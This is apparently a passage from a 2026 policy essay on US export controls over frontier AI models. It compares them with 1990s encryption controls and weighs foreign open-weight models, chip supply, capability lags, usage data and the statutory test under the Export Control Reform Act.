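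The effect on marketing is easier to see with the Japanese company Sakana AI. It had already opened its product Fugu to beta testers in April 2026. The announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promoted performance and convenience and did not mention export controls. When Sakana AI made Fugu generally available in June, it promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and pointed to the order against Anthropic. Sellers of foreign encryption had used the same kind of pitch in 1999.

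Sakana's Fugu is a language model that sends parts of a task to other companies' models and combines the results. These appear to include American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sakana said Fugu could route around any supplier that cut off access. That is useful if the US government acts against one company, but if it restricted all the leading US closed models, Fugu would lose much of what it runs on. In that respect, Fugu is closer to Brokat's add-on for US browsers than to an independent foreign product.

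GLM-5.2 also probably could not replace what Anthropic had withdrawn. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought a Chinese model could match Fable 5 before the end of 2026, which implies that GLM-5.2 did not. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.2 also scored lower on most coding tests than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had never withdrawn.

### The argument from foreign models

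In June 2026 the news site TechCrunch and the security company Luta Security compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s. Others, including Graylin and Rosenwasser, based their arguments on foreign models without mentioning encryption. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about encryption, but nobody in the AI debate appears to have cited Hoffman's 1999 survey itself.

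Graylin and Rosenwasser also differ from Hoffman's team, which wanted to show in 1999 that foreign substitutes already existed. They argue that the control itself creates demand for substitutes, because foreign governments and companies learn from it that they could lose access to US AI overnight. Those governments and companies will then look for alternatives, and the easiest to get are Chinese open models. On this argument, a foreign model can replace a better American one if it is good enough and more dependable.

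This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how many customers switched and why. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family from Alibaba. That shows US developers have competition, but not that the June order caused any customers to leave.

Jamison (2026) similarly argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that blocked customers will turn to competitors and that alternative suppliers tend to stay once they exist. Jamison accepts that restrictions can work for a while and that they make sense against hostile governments or for capabilities with clear military uses, but the June letter was not limited to either case.

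R Street, another think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Controlling easy use was much of what the NSA wanted in 1999, but it helps less with Fable 5, because the government was worried about capable attackers, who are the most likely to make the effort to find a substitute.

The effect of a US control depends on who those attackers are. According to Just Security's essay, the Chinese government may already have powerful closed models, whereas smaller groups may depend more on open ones. A foreign closed model might therefore make a US control useless against one government without helping anyone else, but a foreign open-weight model is available to everyone. The essay opposes controls on US open weights mainly for practical reasons. To keep a published model from particular foreigners, a developer would have to check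 the identity of everyone who downloads it, and the model would then no longer be open.

### The case for controlling access

The strongest argument for the controls is that they can gain time while no comparable foreign model exists. Tang's forecast suggests that in June 2026 the United States was up to about half a year ahead. But Jamison wrote that a new Chinese model "may" already match Mythos in cybersecurity, the ability at issue in the June letter.

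Half a year could be valuable, because defenders who get a model with strong offensive abilities first can find and repair flaws before attackers have it. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. The exemption of 26 June roughly gave defenders this head start by allowing organisations that defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 while most other users still had no access. Closed models also suit a temporary control because the developer can withdraw them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, but no company in 1999 could have recalled an encryption program from its customers' computers.

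But the June order was a poorly designed way to buy time. It covered citizens of allied countries as well as adversaries, and Rozenshtein warned that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government also did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge how dangerous the flaw was.

### Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

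On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions.

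If Kratsios was right, Kimi K3 is a poor example of foreign availability, because Moonshot needed both a US model and US chips to make it. Foreign encryption companies in 1999 did not depend on American products in this way. But Kimi K3 may not be typical. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips.

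Distillation also gives the government a reason to control access to US models, since that might slow the foreign alternatives. Stout disagrees and thinks developers should police their own services, because they can see suspicious accounts and patterns of use long before a regulator can. Anthropic had already disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout's argument is stronger, at least against a nationality rule, because people who already lie to open an account would lie about their nationality too.

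Banning the Chinese models themselves would be hard under existing law. Stout explains that the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but does not stop Americans from downloading what the company publishes. The President's emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok. The government could more easily forbid its own agencies to buy services based on Chinese models, or restrict companies that sell such services. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, predicted that the administration might create vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models instead of banning them. He also argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout answered that customers will keep paying for a frontier model if it is worth the extra money.

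The Chinese government could also restrict access to Chinese open weights. Jamison and R Street both cite reports that it was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, though Moonshot still released Kimi K3 two days after Jamison's article appeared. If China imposed such limits, US controls at the frontier would be less unilateral and critics could cite fewer new foreign models, but people could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. R Street drew the opposite lesson for US policy because American open models might then be the only ones that neither government restricted.

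## How far the encryption precedent applies to open-weight models

The foreign-availability argument has the same steps for encryption and for AI:

1. Foreign products exist.
2. They are comparable to the controlled ones.
3. People can get them without the controlling country's consent.
4. The people whom the control targets would use them.
5. So the control costs domestic firms business and denies its targets little.

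The evidence on quality is much better for AI than it was for encryption in 1999, because several organisations test the models. But foreign AI developers depend on scarce chips, and perhaps on American models, in a way that foreign encryption companies never did.

### Downloads and use

Capable foreign open-weight models exist. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish them. By March 2026 the site had recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. The American total was larger than the Chinese total until the summer of 2025.

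The Chinese share of downloads depends heavily on what one counts. Lambert and Brand put it at about 62 percent for the year to March 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from August 2026, gives 41 percent for the past year. The periods differ, and Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and some other kinds of model, which may explain most of the difference.

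Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated software tests download the same small model again and again, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it privately for a year adds only one to the count. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are a tiny fraction of GLM-5.2's size and far below the threshold of the January 2025 rule.

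Research papers are a better sign of deliberate choice. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Chinese model families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single family. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22 percent of all such papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7 percent.

Graylin and Rosenwasser rely on traffic at OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. They write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models" in 2026. These two numbers appear to come from different measurements. The first fits *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It found that in one week of late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled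 1.2 percent of all tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The second fits OpenRouter data that Gülen (2026) reported in February, when Chinese models handled 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion weekly tokens for the ten most-used models. That is 61 percent of the top ten's traffic, not of all traffic, and the Chinese total may include models with closed weights.

Still, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sharply. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of all OpenRouter traffic over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from July that Chinese models handled roughly 60 percent of the tokens US companies used there. Another estimate put that share at less than 10 percent a year earlier.

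OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily between models, so its users probably switch more readily than most. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably inflates the Chinese share. They also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which may lower it.

### How far behind the best open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That gap is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a lag of about three months.

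The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The lag is about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to the same page.

Government testers have reached similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to a US model from December 2025 and in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that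 Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number does not show which abilities lag and which do not. But these estimates agree fairly well on a lag of about half a year for the ability at issue in the June 2026 letter.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast the leading models improve. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Suppose that open models follow the same trend g months behind, and that their lag in task length equals their lag on benchmarks. The leading model can then handle tasks 2^(g/3.6)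 times as long as the open model can, or about 3.2 times as long when the lag is six months. The table applies this formula to measured lags, using 27 hours, the longest task length METR reported for a public model, as the leading model's task length.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Leader's task length relative to the follower's | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
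| 6.5 months | Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 3.5 times | 7.7 hours |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 4.7 times | 5.8 hours |

These numbers are only illustrative, since both assumptions could easily be wrong. The ratio matters most to a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, while the lag in months matters more if the goal is to stop one dangerous ability from spreading. On these assumptions, an open model reaches the leader's present level within about four to eight months, regardless of how far the leader has advanced by then.

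Encryption had no such lag because the ciphers were public. A company in Estonia that implemented one correctly had its full strength on the first day. Once there were too many possible keys for any intelligence agency to search, a longer key also gave the user little more protection. A better AI model, by contrast, may keep giving an attacker or a defender an advantage over someone with a worse one.

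### Chips and American models

Writing encryption software took little more than a personal computer, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, and it gets only about 40 percent as much from each megawatt because Huawei's Ascend chips are less efficient.

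Two sites cannot represent two countries, especially since Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. But estimates of chip production also suggest a US lead. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

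Chinese developers have made good models despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as high on the index, 148 against 150, with about one eleventh of the estimated computation.

A rough calculation suggests that such a model needs little of China's computing power. If Horinger's chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the site could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about three days and GPT-5's in about a month. This estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and the chips needed to serve customers, and it assumes that Huawei's software works well at that scale. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer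 Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The shortage is a good explanation of why Chinese models are behind, but it gives little reason to expect that new ones will stop appearing.

Foreign developers may also depend on American models. After the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, The Decoder wrote that K3's weak results in cybersecurity lend support to the accusation. A developer who copies another model's answers may pick up its common skills and miss the rarer ones, but a developer who put less effort into cybersecurity would get the same result. How much of Chinese models' ability comes from American outputs is unknown. If much of it does, Chinese developers need continued access to American models to stay only half a year behind, and controls on access might widen the gap.

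### A few suppliers

Hundreds of foreign companies sold encryption in 1999, so no single government could have cut off the supply. But today's leading open-weight models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models that Lambert and Brand recorded. Alibaba already keeps some of its larger Qwen models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

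Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release, so the limits that the Chinese government is reportedly considering could still hurt them. Some developers also attach conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company before offering the model, although they do not need the US government's consent.

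Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, though those weights would age quickly as a commercial product. If METR's trend continued, the leading models would handle tasks ten times longer after a year, while the downloaded model stayed the same. That would matter a great deal to a business that wants the best model, but less to someone attacking old software that its owners never update. The Decoder reports that UK AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber abilities of open models.

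### Whether the targets would switch

Most usage figures describe developers and researchers, who choose a model for its price, quality or convenience. The attackers who worried the government in June 2026 have an extra reason to prefer open weights, because no company can watch what they do or close their accounts.

The safeguards on open models may not be much of an obstacle to them either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help develop cyber exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models CAISI used for comparison. In an experiment Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

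GLM-5.3 could do this despite being six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. When open models already have an ability, capable attackers have good reason to use them, and a control on American models denies those attackers almost nothing. This does not apply to abilities that only the newest closed models have, because attackers have no comparable model to switch to yet.

### Delay and the statutory test

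A control on closed models therefore cannot keep a capability from others for long, but it may delay them by several months if it takes effect quickly. Companies would have had to comply with the January 2025 rule about four months after the government issued it, which is as long as the whole gap on Epoch AI's general index. The June 2026 letter took effect within hours.

US law requires officials to consider some of these questions. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4817(a)(2)(B), they must take three factors into account:

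- the development of the technology in foreign countries
- the effect that export controls may have on its development in the United States
- the effectiveness of the controls in limiting its spread to foreign countries

These factors apply to controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". In *AI Export Controls*, an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Cremean (2025) treats them as the test for putting a type of AI on the Commerce Department's control list. Officials must weigh the factors but can still impose a control when foreign products exist, and Cremean expects courts to defer to them. Even so, officials have a stricter duty than they did under President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption, which let them ignore foreign availability. Catch-all controls, which cover US products going to forbidden users or for forbidden uses, apply whether or not a product is on the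 control list.

The export regulations also have foreign-availability provisions that let the Commerce Department lift a control when comparable foreign items exist. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that officials apply these provisions to one item at a time. That makes them a poor fit for a model that can produce many kinds of controlled information.

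Cremean concludes that controls on AI software have "limited effectiveness" on all three factors. Many models are already open, and people can copy software or steal closed weights. American developers rely on foreign researchers, shared code and foreign sales, so controls could slow them down too. And adversaries can do damage with fairly basic AI, which they can probably get elsewhere. Cremean would keep controls for specialised closed systems that are hard to find abroad, such as AI that locates military targets in satellite images.

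The best reply to Cremean's argument is that it is much stronger for open and older models than for the newest closed ones. Cremean wrote that DeepSeek's r1 model of January 2025 seemed to match or surpass its US equivalents, but CAISI later found a newer DeepSeek model eight months behind. The legal test is whether a control would limit a technology's spread, and delaying it by several months does limit it. Cremean partly accepts this, comparing a useful control to a well-placed timeout that the United States must use to strengthen its own industry. A new model with unusual cyber abilities could also fall under Cremean's exception for specialised systems until an open model catches up. Cremean is probably right about open and older models, but too pessimistic about short controls on new closed ones.

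The disagreement extends to chips. Cremean thinks chip controls bring marginal short-term benefits and may backfire by pushing China to build its own industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that US controls had "almost certainly slowed" Huawei, which needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend 910 chip and make it in China. CFR warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. If sales on that scale helped Chinese developers catch up, controls on closed models would also gain less time.

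### What an AI version of the 1999 survey would measure

Researchers would do better to start from the ability that a control targets, because counting models would be of little use. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Qwen alone, and very few of them matter to any control. Researchers could test the best foreign models on the targeted ability with the safeguards removed, and record how many months after a US model each one reached the same level. They would also need to find out what hardware it takes to run each model at that level, which chips the developer trained it on and how much the developer relied on the outputs of US models. If they repeated the survey with the same tests, a change in the results would not simply reflect a more thorough search, as it could in 1999.

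Use of the models would be harder to measure. Cloud companies could report how much computing their customers use for each model, and a sample of businesses and government agencies could describe what they run privately. Attackers would not answer such a survey, so evidence of their use would have to come from investigations of attacks.

The 18 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's two models were under the export order may be the best available test of whether customers switch. A company that sold access to Fable 5 could check which models its Fable 5 customers used before, during and after the suspension. Some customers would have tried Z.ai's GLM-5.2 anyway, because it was released the same week, so the company could compare its Fable 5 customers with customers of OpenAI and Google models, who had not lost access. If most Fable 5 users moved to another American model, foreign availability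 had little to do with what the order cost Anthropic.
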